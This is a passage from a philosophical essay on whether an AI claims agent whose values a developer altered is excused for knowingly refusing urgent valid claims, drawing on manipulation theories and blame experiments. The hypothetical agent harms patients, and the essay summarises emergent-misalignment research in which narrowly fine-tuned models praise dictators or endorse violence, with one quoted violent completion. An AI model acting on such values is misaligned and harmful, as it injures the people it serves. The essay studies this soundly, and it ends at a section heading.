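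This standard is close to Frankfurt's and has the same difficulty with Beth, who also endorsed values that someone else had chosen for her. Anthropic's admission covers part of the problem. A developer that can train a model to have certain values can presumably also train it to approve of them. The standard also applies equally to good and bad values. A claims agent that consistently ranked costs above injuries, and still approved of this ranking after thinking it over, would own the ranking just as Claude would own its values. It could not excuse a refusal by pointing out that its developer had made it that way.

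## Which later changes to an AI system's values would excuse it?

Unlike a system built to refuse claims, the claims agent had better priorities before its developer changed them, so it may have an excuse. How good that excuse is depends on how much the developer changed and what the agent could still do about it.

In each version below, the agent refuses the same valid and urgent claim, knowing that refusing will probably injure the patient. We still assume that the agent has the capacities needed for culpability.

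- *Built.* The developer trained it from the start to put costs first.
- *Overwritten.* It used to put patients first. Last week the developer fine-tuned it, and it now ranks costs far above injuries.
- *Nudged.* Fine-tuning made it slightly more reluctant to pay, but it could still have approved this claim and usually approves claims like it.
- *Instructed.* Its trained values are the same as before, but a system prompt tells it to refuse expensive claims.
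- *Agreed.* The developer explained the planned change and its likely effects, and the agent accepted it.
- *Settled.* The developer changed it years ago. It has since reviewed its priorities and endorsed them.
- *Side effect.* The developer trained it only to bargain harder with hospitals over prices. It also began to put costs ahead of patients, which nobody wanted or noticed.

Does the agent have an excuse?

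| Version | Structuralism | Historicism | Causal-source account | Incompatibilism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | No | Not because of bypassing | Only if the developer keeps control | Yes, if determined |
| Overwritten | No | Yes | Only if the developer keeps control | Yes, if determined |
| Nudged | No | No, or a slight one | No | Yes, if determined |
| Instructed | Perhaps, if it obeys unwillingly | No | Only if someone keeps adjusting the prompt | Yes, if determined |
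| Agreed | No | A weak one at most | Only if the developer keeps control | Yes, if determined |
| Settled | No | Not if the review was genuine | Only if the developer still has control | Yes, if determined |
| Side effect | No | Yes, if the change was radical | Probably not | Yes, if determined |

The incompatibilist gives the same answer whoever altered the agent, because the answer depends on whether earlier causes settled the refusal. A language model draws its words using random numbers, but computers usually produce those numbers by a fixed calculation, in which case earlier causes did settle the refusal. If the numbers were truly random, we could not decide from incompatibilism alone whether to blame the agent.

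Structuralists ignore the agent's history, so they have a reason to excuse it only in the *Instructed* version, where its actions conflict with its present values. Matheson (2013), in *Compatibilism and personal identity*, quotes an exception Frankfurt made to his hard line, for someone who is "a pig against his will". An agent that still ranks patients first, and refuses only because the prompt requires it to, might qualify. But developers also train models to follow system prompts, and the agent may on balance want to follow this one. It would then resemble an employee who disapproves of an order but carries it out, and would have little excuse. Historicists have even less reason to excuse it, since nobody changed its values.

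Mele's condition does not exactly fit the *Overwritten* version, because the claims agent may have had its old values for only a few months and was not responsible for them. But Mele does not require that responsibility, and the number of years seems inessential. He also intends the condition to cover changes that no manipulator caused, so it can excuse the agent in the *Side effect* version too.

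Suppose that in the *Nudged* version, fine-tuning raises refusals of valid urgent claims from 10 in 100 to 15. On the invented figures used earlier, the agent's decision to refuse makes a difference of 90 patients in 100. The nudge makes a difference of only 4.5, so the developer is not the causal source. Historicists also have little to excuse. Five of the fifteen refusals would not have happened without the nudge but, as with Carl's extra snacks, that is no reason to excuse the agent for those five and blame it for the other ten. De Marco, citing Kaiserman, mentions a reason to blame it slightly less for all fifteen. An influence that changes what agents do without giving them a reason to do it may make them less sensitive to reasons generally. Even a hard-liner could accept this.

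On the causal-source account, the agent has a weaker excuse in the *Side effect* version than in the *Overwritten* one. A developer that never aimed at refusals, and would have stopped them if it had noticed, is only loosely connected to this refusal. Carelessness raises the same problem for this account as the storm that changed Natalie. Two agents could have the same values and the same past, yet one would lack an excuse because its developer was careless rather than controlling.

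### Does training bypass the agent's judgment?

Historicists would excuse the overwritten agent only if fine-tuning bypassed its capacity to assess its own values. Fine-tuning appears to do this, because the agent never has to consider whether the answers it is learning to give are right. Training changes the agent's parameters even if it would have judged those answers wrong.

Fine-tuning may excuse a model even if each training step changes very little. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned a range of models in about 43 steps each, and no single step would count as a radical transformation. Weak signals over a lifetime might not excuse Plum, so perhaps a series of small adjustments does not excuse a model either. But De Marco, answering a similar worry, argues that small influences that follow each other quickly and add up to a large one are closer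 to a single strong influence, especially if the victim has no opportunity between them to shed the new attitudes or learn to resist them. This applies to fine-tuning because the model does not go back to work between steps and think about how it is changing.

Some kinds of training use the model's judgment. When a model judges answers by its developer's written principles, its verdicts help determine how its parameters change, which is closer to education than to surgery. But the model only applies the principles, and the developer can discard verdicts it dislikes. To engage the capacity that historicists care about, the developer would also have to let the model judge the principles themselves.

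The developer could also try to persuade the agent, for example by arguing that the insurer will go bankrupt unless costs fall, which would leave thousands of patients without cover. The agent could examine this argument and reject it. But an argument in a conversation does not change the model's parameters, so its effect normally ends with the conversation unless the system stores it somewhere. When a friend persuades someone to change her priorities, she uses her own judgment and the change lasts. Lasting changes to a language model usually come from training, which does not require the model's judgment. A developer could let the agent think the arguments over and then train it on its own conclusions. That would be fairly close to persuasion, provided that the developer would also have accepted the opposite conclusion.

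Text can change what a model does without giving it a reason. In the earlier tests, rewording a scenario could reverse what a model did, and an argument that succeeds because of its wording has not persuaded the model. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues, who put examples of bad medical or security answers in models' prompts without changing the models' parameters. The models then gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to unrelated questions between 2 and 17 per cent of the time. A system prompt could therefore also bypass a model's judgment if it worked this way rather than by giving the model an instruction it could consider.

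The agent's original concern for patients also came from the developer's training. If training bypasses judgment, it did so the first time too, so we need a reason to count the first set of values as the agent's own and the second as an imposition. Sally's kindness also came partly from other people, but she lived with it for years and could question it. If the developer had retrained the claims agent before it handled any claims, the *Overwritten* version would be little more than the *Built* version with longer training. The excuse is stronger if the agent had already worked for some time, applied its priorities to cases its developer had not foreseen, and had some chance to reconsider those priorities. Historicists have not said how much of this is enough.

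### When narrow training changes other behaviour

A developer may not know how much of an agent it is changing. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When they asked it about subjects other than code, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said it was willing to kill people. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

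*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how the researchers measured misalignment. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The misalignment rate was 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers picked because the results were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

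Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but did not find it in most of the other models they tested. They took 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each. Schreiber and Goldstein counted only a significant difference between the copies as emergent misalignment, because any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun". Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in each of two training runs, and three more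 showed it in one.

Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which medical and security training had larger effects than training on code, and other research in which models became misaligned after learning to get high scores by exploiting the scoring method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The studies used different questions and judges, so we can't use their rates to rank the models.

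Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. One is that the training examples are evidence about their author. A reckless or malicious person might write flawed code and give no warning, so training on such code makes the model better at writing as that person would on every subject. The other is that the broad change is a by-product, because some of the parameter changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

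To test these explanations, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences partly followed the same pattern across four unrelated subjects, and this pattern was present before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding it to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

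This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something already in that model, but it comes from a single model. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention was not very precise. Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs also did not reproduce the original contrast, since the copies trained on code for a security course gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5 to 8 per cent) as those trained on plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 per cent).

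Other findings also suggest that a model's earlier state affects how it changes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its activations before fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar patterns of activation in separately fine-tuned models, but these models have not necessarily acquired the same values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

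If the explanation in terms of evidence is right, the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the examples mean, so fine-tuning is less like brain surgery than it first appeared. But the model would only be inferring what sort of author to imitate, not judging whether it should resemble that author, so training would still bypass the model's capacity to assess its values.

These experiments make it harder to separate local from global manipulation. A developer who trains the claims agent to save money may intend a change as limited as Judith's implanted desire to punch Jane, but may change the agent as thoroughly as the scientists changed Paul. The agent would then have lost some of the standards it could have used to notice that anything was wrong, so historicists would have more reason to excuse it.

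However, the published rates of misaligned answers weaken the case for an excuse. Sally had no kindness left, but a model that gives a misaligned answer one time in five has kept most of its old dispositions. If an agent's surviving values could have led it to pay the claim, it does not meet the fourth part of Mele's condition. But those rates are for questions outside the trained task, and fine-tuning usually changes behaviour on the task itself much more completely. A claims agent whose values were overwritten might therefore have a good excuse for refusing valid claims, which its developer trained it to do, and a weaker one for lying to a patient about the appeals process.

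Researchers disagree about how easily a developer could avoid such side effects. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the misalignment appeared after the models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the narrow task. In five of seven cases, the researchers could avoid it by stopping training early, losing no more than a tenth of what the model had learned. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found no runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. Both results could be right, since a model whose training stops early has learned slightly less. For a historicist, how easily the developer could have avoided the side effects affects how much to blame the developer, but not the agent's excuse.

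### Is it still the same agent?

Sally wakes up with the same body and memories, but an AI agent might not survive fine-tuning. If fine-tuning ends one agent and creates another, the original agent, which put patients first, never refused the claim and needs no excuse. The new agent refused it but never had better values to lose, so the *Overwritten* version becomes the *Built* version and bypassing no longer provides an excuse.

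Whether changing a system's values replaces the original agent depends on what we take the agent to be. If it is a set of parameters, it can't be one exact set, because then every training step would create a new agent. Perhaps it survives as long as each step is small, just as people survive gradual change. But the developer can save a copy before fine-tuning and later run both versions, and two separate agents can't both be the original. The unchanged copy seems the better candidate. If so, the agent that cared about patients still exists on a disk, and the one refusing claims is its successor.

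If the agent is instead a single instance, meaning one run of the model through one conversation or task, then fine-tuning never alters an agent's values. Each instance starts after training, so the values it gets from the parameters are its original ones. Only something that happens during the run, such as a new instruction or an adjustment to the model's activations, could change an existing agent's values.

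The agent might also be the character that the model's answers present. Nadaf's results suggest that fine-tuning can bring out a character that the model could already produce. Matheson borrows an example from the television series *Twin Peaks*, in which a spirit called Bob sometimes takes over a man called Leland and uses his body to do terrible things, for which Bob, not Leland, is to blame. If the kind and callous claims agents are as distinct as Leland and Bob, the callous one refused the claims and has no excuse. But one shared pattern of activations is weak evidence of two agents. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that a pattern for honesty extracted from the original Llama model still worked in the misaligned one, raising its score on a test of honesty from 46.2 per cent to between 74.6 and 79.4, depending on the method. This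 fits a changed agent slightly better than a new one.

Matheson thinks questions of identity cause trouble for historicism in general. To treat Sally as a victim, historicists have to say that she survived the loss of her values. Suppose they say this because most of her psychology stayed the same. Now imagine that neuroscientists leave Chuck his murderous values but replace the rest of his psychology, including his memories, with Sally's. The resulting person then kills a neighbour. By the same standard, he is a new person who did not develop his values himself, yet he seems just as guilty as Chuck was.

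Historicists could answer that Chuck is still the same human animal. Matheson then imagines that surgeons move Chuck's cerebrum into a body they have just built, and the resulting man, Chuckie, kills a family. Chuckie is a new animal with no past, but he seems guilty too. Either way, historicists have to excuse someone who seems blameworthy, so Matheson concludes that they have no advantage over structuralists, who have to blame Sally.

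This argument works only if people need a past in which they made their values their own to be responsible, as Fischer and Ravizza believe. Mele's condition excuses a person who lost certain earlier values. A new person has none to lose, so the condition excuses neither Chuckie nor the man with Sally's memories. Matheson replies that Mele tacitly requires such a past too, since Mele explains the difference between the two killers by saying that Chuck developed his values "under [his] own steam". That is a fair criticism of how Mele argued in 1995, but a historicist can drop this requirement and say only that Sally is excused because she lost her earlier values.

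Matheson's surgical operations are routine for AI systems. A developer can move a model to new hardware, or replace its memory without changing its priorities, and neither change would plausibly excuse the model. Matheson proposes that identity does not matter to responsibility over time. He imagines Clive, who lives for a thousand years and changes gradually until he remembers nothing of his youth and shares none of its character. Clive is the same person throughout, but it seems absurd to blame him at 1,000 for what he did at 20. Matheson suggests that a past act remains a person's own to the extent that it fits the story they could truthfully tell about their life.

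On this view, whether the agent that refused the claim is excused does not depend on whether fine-tuning created it. Identity matters more if the developer discovers the injury and restores the old parameters. The restored agent puts patients first and does not remember the refusal. Blaming it would be as strange as blaming Clive, even if some theory of identity counted it as the same agent that refused the claim.

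### When the agent agreed to the change

An agent that understood and accepted its developer's plan would not meet Mele's condition, which requires a lack of consent. But its consent would be based on priorities the developer had trained into it, possibly including a willingness to accept whatever the developer proposed.

Cyr's *Carving a Life from Legacy* (2018) discusses a related problem in Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". A brain tumour and its treatment leave the narrator, Mark, unable to feel anything but dread for almost two decades. A doctor then implants a network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and at first Mark likes everything. New software lets him adjust his own tastes. He decides to crave fruit instead of junk food, and he deliberately falls in love with a woman named Julia. He wonders whether he really chose her, since he wanted to love someone only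 because the donors had wanted to. He later decides that everybody's preferences come from somewhere, and that having 4,000 donors as extra ancestors makes little difference.

Cyr thinks Mark is right and uses the idea to defend structuralism. If anyone ever acts freely, there must be a first time. That person cannot have controlled the character behind the first free act, because controlling it would have taken an earlier free act. Lack of control over one's character therefore cannot rule out freedom, and Cyr concludes that even someone like Sally can act freely. Cyr allows that Sally has less freedom than a person who shaped her own character, much as a novice tennis player has less control over a serve than an expert. On Cyr's view, the "no" in the table for the *Overwritten* version would mean that the agent is to blame, but less than it would otherwise be.

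The argument shows that freedom can begin with a character one did not choose, but it shows less about replacing a character someone already has. A child who acts freely for the first time has not lost any earlier values, and people tend to blame children less anyway.

Mark can also change his mind about Julia because he keeps the software, whereas the claims agent usually can't alter its own parameters after the developer has finished. The agent's agreement should count for more if it could have refused and the developer would then have stopped. Otherwise, the agent only approved of a change that was going to happen anyway.

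Even an agent that really consented to being changed may not be fully to blame for what it does later. *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Matheson, 2023) compares two women who manipulate themselves. Jill takes a pill that will make her flail her arms a minute later, walks into a china shop and smashes everything. She is fully responsible, although she could not control her arms at the time. Tracy, a vicious 25-year-old neuroscientist, builds a machine that in fifty years will give her an irresistible desire to kill George, and erases her memory of it. She gradually becomes a kind person, marries George and has a family with him. When she is 75, the machine switches on and she kills him.

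Matheson thinks Tracy at 75 is only partly responsible. She is the same person who built the machine, but her character has changed so much that her younger self is "practically distinct" from her and might as well have been someone else. She is still more responsible than a man whom strangers manipulated in the same way. Matheson's explanation is that she still has a duty to make amends, even though she is not a fitting target of anger and resentment, as people with that duty usually are.

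Unlike Tracy at 75, the claims agent in the *Agreed* version wants to do what it does. Matheson's distinction may still apply. The agent that accepted the change cared about patients, and the agent that refused the claim does not, so they could be practically distinct even if they are the same agent. If the earlier agent knew that the change would lead to injuries, it did wrong by agreeing. The later agent might not deserve anger for that agreement, but it might still owe the patient whatever repair it could make, such as reopening the claim. This would not settle how much blame it deserves for the refusal itself.

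Endorsement after the change raises similar doubts. De Marco requires that an agent have an opportunity to reconsider its new values, and time alone does not provide one. If the system starts each conversation afresh and remembers none of the patients it refused, ten years in service give it no more experience of its new priorities than one afternoon. To reconsider them, it would need a record of what its decisions had led to. And since it cannot retrain itself, it could shed the new priorities only if its developer would restore the old ones when it asked.

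Some developers retrain their models too often for any of this to happen. De Marco considers a man whose values change repeatedly throughout his life, each time as radically as Sally's, and argues that a historicist can excuse what he does soon after each change. A developer that overwrote the claims agent's priorities every month would give it a new excuse each time, and the agent might never become responsible for anything those priorities led it to do.

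## Do people blame manipulated agents and machines less?

The arguments about Sally, Plum and Ernie all rely on a judgment about whether a manipulated person seems blameless. Philosophers usually report their own reactions and assume that others share them. Since about 2010, researchers have tested this assumption by giving people short stories, changing a detail for some readers, and comparing how much each group blames the main character.

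### Bill and Dr. Z

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story partly based on Pereboom's Plum. In the story, Bill hates Mrs. White, thinks calmly about what to do, kills her, and approves of what he has done. Half the participants read that Dr. Z, an indoctrination expert, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and secretly arranged his upbringing so that he would want Mrs. White dead. The other half read that another family adopted Bill before Dr. Z could begin, and that Bill came to hate her by chance. Only 36 per cent of the first group agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent of the second. The first group was also less willing to call him morally responsible.

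Incompatibilists would say that people excuse Bill because the ultimate source of his values lies outside him. Sripada tested another explanation by asking participants whether Bill had acted on false or missing information, and whether the killing reflected who he was "deep down inside". Their answers statistically accounted for 82 per cent of the difference between the groups in how free and responsible they thought Bill was, and the remaining difference was not significant. This favours compatibilists, since it suggests that people excused Bill because they thought the indoctrination had left him ignorant or at odds with his real self.

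But this kind of analysis cannot easily show which judgment came first. A reader who already felt that Bill was not to blame might then agree that the killing did not reflect the real Bill. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Bjornsson also mentions critics who think Sripada's statistical method is flawed.

Sripada's second experiment is better evidence because it changed the story itself. Another 120 people read the Dr. Z version with an extra paragraph, which said that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and had core values that permitted killing her. Cova reports in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that a majority now said Bill killed her of his own free will. The paragraph changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. It also said that Bill was "not a robot who simply does as others instruct", which suggests that Sripada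 expected people to excuse a robot more readily.

### What the manipulator intended

In 2013 Feltz tested people's reactions to Pereboom's four stories. According to Cova, participants tended to hold the manipulated agents responsible once Feltz had controlled for whether a manipulator intended the killing. So the manipulator's intention may itself reduce how much people blame the agent.

Phillips and Shaw tested this in *Manipulating morality*. In their main story, a government destroys its country's farm machinery and food stores. During the resulting shortage, industrial workers raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. In one version the government planned all this to start a war, and in the other it destroyed the food by accident. The workers know nothing about any plan and face the same shortage either way. Yet the 78 participants agreed less strongly that the workers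 should be blamed when the government had planned the raid (an average rating of 4.35, against 5.32). The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized.

In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid on a particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.89 against 4.27, or 0.22 standard deviations). If people judge AI systems in the same way, they will blame the claims agent least if its developer wanted this particular claim refused, and more if its new priorities were an accidental side effect. Waller's theory has similar implications, because it holds that an agent deserves less blame for doing what someone else effectively intended.

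In the second experiment, participants blamed the government equally in both versions, so they were not just moving blame from the workers to the government. In later experiments with four different stories, the reduction in blame depended on how far participants thought the manipulator had *made* the agent act, not on how badly they thought the manipulator had behaved.

Deery and Nahmias could welcome this result, because on their theory a manipulator can be the causal source of what someone else does. Someone who planned the raid might have tried again if it had failed, so the plan would be more stably related to the killings than an accident would. A hard-liner could answer that the workers had the same choice in both versions, and that an intention they knew nothing about could not have made that choice harder. The experiments show that people treat the intention as relevant, but they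 don't show whether people are right to do so. The government also changed only the workers' circumstances, not their values.

There is also some evidence that bypassing the agent's own mental states matters. In experiments that separate the features of manipulation, bypassing lowers people's judgments of the agent's responsibility the most. That result fits the historicist view better than the view that only intention matters.

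### Good and bad actions

Another explanation, from Cova, is that people hold an agent responsible for what comes from the agent's true self. Other research has found that people tend to think everyone is good deep down. If Cova is right, manipulation should seem to excuse a murderer more than it takes credit away from a benefactor, because the good act still looks like something the benefactor really wanted to do.

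Cova tested this with Sripada's expanded story about Bill and with two stories in which a goddess designs Bill as Diana designed Ernie. Participants rated whether Bill was responsible, whether he deserved blame or praise, and whether he deserved punishment or reward. The table gives the average of these ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| What Bill does | Manipulated or designed | Neither |
|---|---|---|
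| Kills Mrs. White | 1.29 | 2.61 |
| Saves Mrs. White | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| Kills his aunt to inherit from her | 1.90 | 2.73 |
| Gives his inheritance to found a homeless shelter | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| Keeps a wallet containing $500 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Returns the wallet | 1.82 | 1.87 |

In all three pairs, manipulation or design clearly lowered the score only for the bad act. This fits poorly with the view that Chuck would deserve no credit for his good deeds after psychologists had made him kind. But the psychologists changed Chuck overnight, whereas Dr. Z shaped Bill from infancy, so the cases may not be comparable.

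Most participants also held Ernie, the goddess's creation, responsible. His overall score was above zero for 88 per cent of those who read about the aunt or the shelter, and for 78 per cent of those who read about the wallet. It is therefore wrong to assume that people agree he is innocent, at least outside philosophy.

Determinism seems to have made little difference. In one version of the story about the aunt, the goddess creates Bill knowing only that there is a 95 per cent chance he will kill. The score was 2.23, not significantly different from when she was certain, but significantly lower than when she had no part in creating him. If people excuse Bill at all, it is probably not because earlier causes made his act inevitable. This counts against Pereboom's claim that determinism best explains such judgments.

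Cova's own explanation is less well supported. Participants thought that the designed Bill who founded a shelter had acted less from his true self than the ordinary Bill had, but they held him just as responsible, which the theory does not predict. The evidence from the wallet experiment is also weaker than it looks in the table. Cova originally compared four versions, all of which mentioned the goddess, and found no significant difference between them. The difference in the table appeared only after Cova recruited more people to read a version without the goddess.

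None of these characters closely resembles Sally. Dr. Z shapes Bill from infancy, the goddess designs him before birth, and the government does not change the workers' values. So the results apply more to the *Built* version of the claims agent than to the *Overwritten* one. If Cova is right about the true self, people may sympathize more with an overwritten agent, because they will have seen it put patients first. But they may think that an AI system has no true self, and then the effect could disappear.

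### Do people blame machines?

The best-known comparison of people, companies and machines is *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021). In its story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Each of the 513 participants read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the season was dry or rainy. Many people became seriously ill in the dry season, but nobody did in the rainy one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

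Knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. It accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, whereas the type of agent accounted for about 4 per cent. Participants judged the action about equally wrong whoever did it. They were also about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee did, even though they could have said instead that the robot merely "had information".

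However, if people became ill, participants blamed the robot significantly less than the employee or the company. They even blamed a robot that knowingly took a risk less if people became ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people are usually blamed more when the outcome is worse. They suggest that participants look for a human who is really responsible when someone is hurt, and have less need to do so when nobody is hurt. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because participants could not blame the robot's makers. Participants also rated the robot's knowledge lower than the employee's when both knowingly caused illness, which might explain some of the difference in blame.

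The claims agent knowingly caused an injury, so it resembles the robot that participants were reluctant to blame. But other research has found different results. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked people about bail decisions for real defendants, whom a risk-assessment program called COMPAS had scored in Florida in 2013 and 2014. In one survey of 200 people, either an AI program or a human judge advised the judge who made the decision. In the other, of 194 people, the program or the human judge decided alone. Each person read eight cases, learned whether each defendant later committed another crime, and rated the adviser or decision-maker on eight kinds of responsibility.

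People gave the programs and the human judges similar ratings for blame, for causing the outcome and for owing compensation. But they were more likely to say that a human had the task, the authority, the necessary skills and a duty to see that the task was done properly. Of all the statements, they agreed most strongly that both humans and programs should justify their decisions. In Shoemaker's terms, people seem more willing to demand answers from a machine than to hold it accountable.

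The similar ratings for blame are not strong evidence that people think machines and humans are equally blameworthy. Blame and compensation received the lowest ratings of the eight, perhaps because many other things affect whether a defendant commits another crime. If people hardly blame anyone, a difference between humans and machines is hard to detect. Stuart and Kneer also cite research by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed robots *more* than humans for certain decisions with bad consequences. Whether people blame machines less seems to depend on what the machine does and who else they could blame.

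### Delegating to a machine

In 2017, ticket prices on German domestic flights rose sharply after one of Lufthansa's competitors went bankrupt. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of the German competition authority replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people can reduce the blame they receive by relying on a machine.

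In 2019 Feier and colleagues had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's bonus or to delegate. Some could delegate to another participant and others to an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the delegator's pay by up to 40 units (4 euros), and stated in advance what they would do in each possible case.

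Participants considering a failure by the algorithm gave the person who had delegated to it 12.96 units on average, compared with 8.53 for someone who had failed without delegating. When the option was to delegate to a human instead, delegators received 8.26 and non-delegators 7.29, which is not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

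This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The advantage of delegating to a machine was only 4.43 units, or about 44 cents, and was barely significant. Finding a significant difference in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Delegating to the algorithm also earned 3.22 units more than not delegating even when the answer was right. That difference was not significant, but it was nearly as large, so participants may have just liked the decision to use the algorithm.

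Even if the effect is real, it might not help the developer of the claims agent. The delegators in this experiment wanted a good result and had a reasonable way to get it. But in Phillips and Shaw's first experiment, participants blamed the government more when it had intended the raid (6.27 against 5.05). A developer that deliberately trained its agent to refuse valid claims would look more like that government than like a student who trusted an algorithm with a puzzle.

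### The experiment that would test altered values

None of these experiments varied whether a developer had changed a machine's values. The machine studies also involved an imaginary robot, a risk-scoring program, and a puzzle-solving algorithm, and they all predate the wide use of chatbots and agents based on language models. People who talk to such systems every day may have different attitudes.

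A better test could use the claims agent. Every version of the story would describe the same refusal, the same accurate prediction of injury and the same injured patient. In some versions, the agent would have put costs first from the beginning. In others, it would have put patients first until its developer retrained it, either to produce refusals or for an unrelated purpose. In another, its priorities would have changed through its own experience of handling claims, without retraining. Other participants would read matching stories about a human claims handler whose values someone had altered. All participants would rate separately how much they blamed the agent and whoever altered it. They would also judge what the agent knew, whether the refusal reflected its true self, and who made it act.

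The experimenters would also need to ask whether the agent can be blamed for anything. If people blame the human handler much less after the alteration but blame the AI agent equally little in every version, this could mean either that they reject the excuse for machines or that they think machines are exempt from blame altogether.

Such an experiment would need about 325 people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Phillips and Shaw's second experiment. It would need more people to show that altered values excuse people and machines to different degrees.

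### How much these judgments count

Some philosophical arguments depend on a claim about what people find intuitive, and experiments can test such claims. If a philosopher assumes that designed agents are obviously innocent, Cova's results are a good reason to ask for an argument. But the results do not show that those agents are guilty, because a majority can be wrong about who deserves blame.

Cova gives ordinary judgments more weight than this. On Cova's view, moral responsibility comes from attitudes and practices that existed before philosophy, and is not a technical notion that philosophers invented, so there may be no deeper truth about it that experts are better placed to see. Strawson's account of resentment gives this view some support, because it also starts from how people treat one another. But existing practice provides little guidance on retrained software.

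Mele doubts that untrained people's judgments tell us much about complicated theoretical questions. He would rather ask people who have thought hard about free will and are still undecided about compatibilism. He has some reason for caution, since Cova excluded about a quarter of the participants in the experiment about the aunt and the shelter for failing comprehension or attention checks. Cova replies that Mele himself expects some of these more reflective people to react differently to a murder and a donation, much as ordinary participants did. But Mele was only guessing, and none of these experiments tested such people.

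Experiments may be more useful for learning what causes a judgment than whether it is correct. Sripada cites psychological research showing that people are often bad at identifying which feature of a situation caused their reaction. Philosophers presumably have this problem too. Someone who is sure that determinism makes Plum innocent may actually be reacting to the neuroscientists' intentions.

An experiment that finds the cause of a moral judgment can cast doubt on that judgment, but only with the help of a moral premise that the experiment cannot supply. The inverse outcome effect looks like a mistake because a robot that knowingly poisons people hardly deserves less blame than one that takes the same risk and is lucky. It is less clear that people are mistaken when they blame the workers less because a government planned the raid. The plan matters on Deery and Nahmias's theory, and people's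 ratings of blame cannot show whether that theory is right.

Stuart and Kneer also argue that these judgments are worth studying even if people are wrong to blame machines, because the habit may spread and eventually acquire moral and legal significance. Lawmakers and developers would then have to take it into account, though blaming machines might still be unfair to them or too lenient on the people who trained them.

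## Does criminal law excuse a defendant whose values were altered?

Ordinary people often blame a wrongdoer less if he was manipulated, but criminal courts usually still convict him. For a serious crime, prosecutors normally have to prove a prohibited act and the state of mind the crime requires, which lawyers call *mens rea*, or the guilty mind. The defendant can still escape conviction by showing, for instance, that mental illness left him unable to understand what he was doing. But if he had the guilty mind and was capable of obeying the law, it rarely matters how he came to want to commit the crime. *Indoctrination and Social Influence as a Defense to Crime*, by Robinson and Lindsay Holcomb, calls this a "snapshot view" of the offender. In this respect criminal law is close to structuralism.

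Criminal codes apply to human beings and, in many countries, to companies, so the claims agent could not be a defendant today. To see how existing defences would apply to it, we must assume that it could stand trial, that it has the capacities needed for culpability, and that injuring a patient by knowingly refusing a valid claim is a crime.

### A drugged intent

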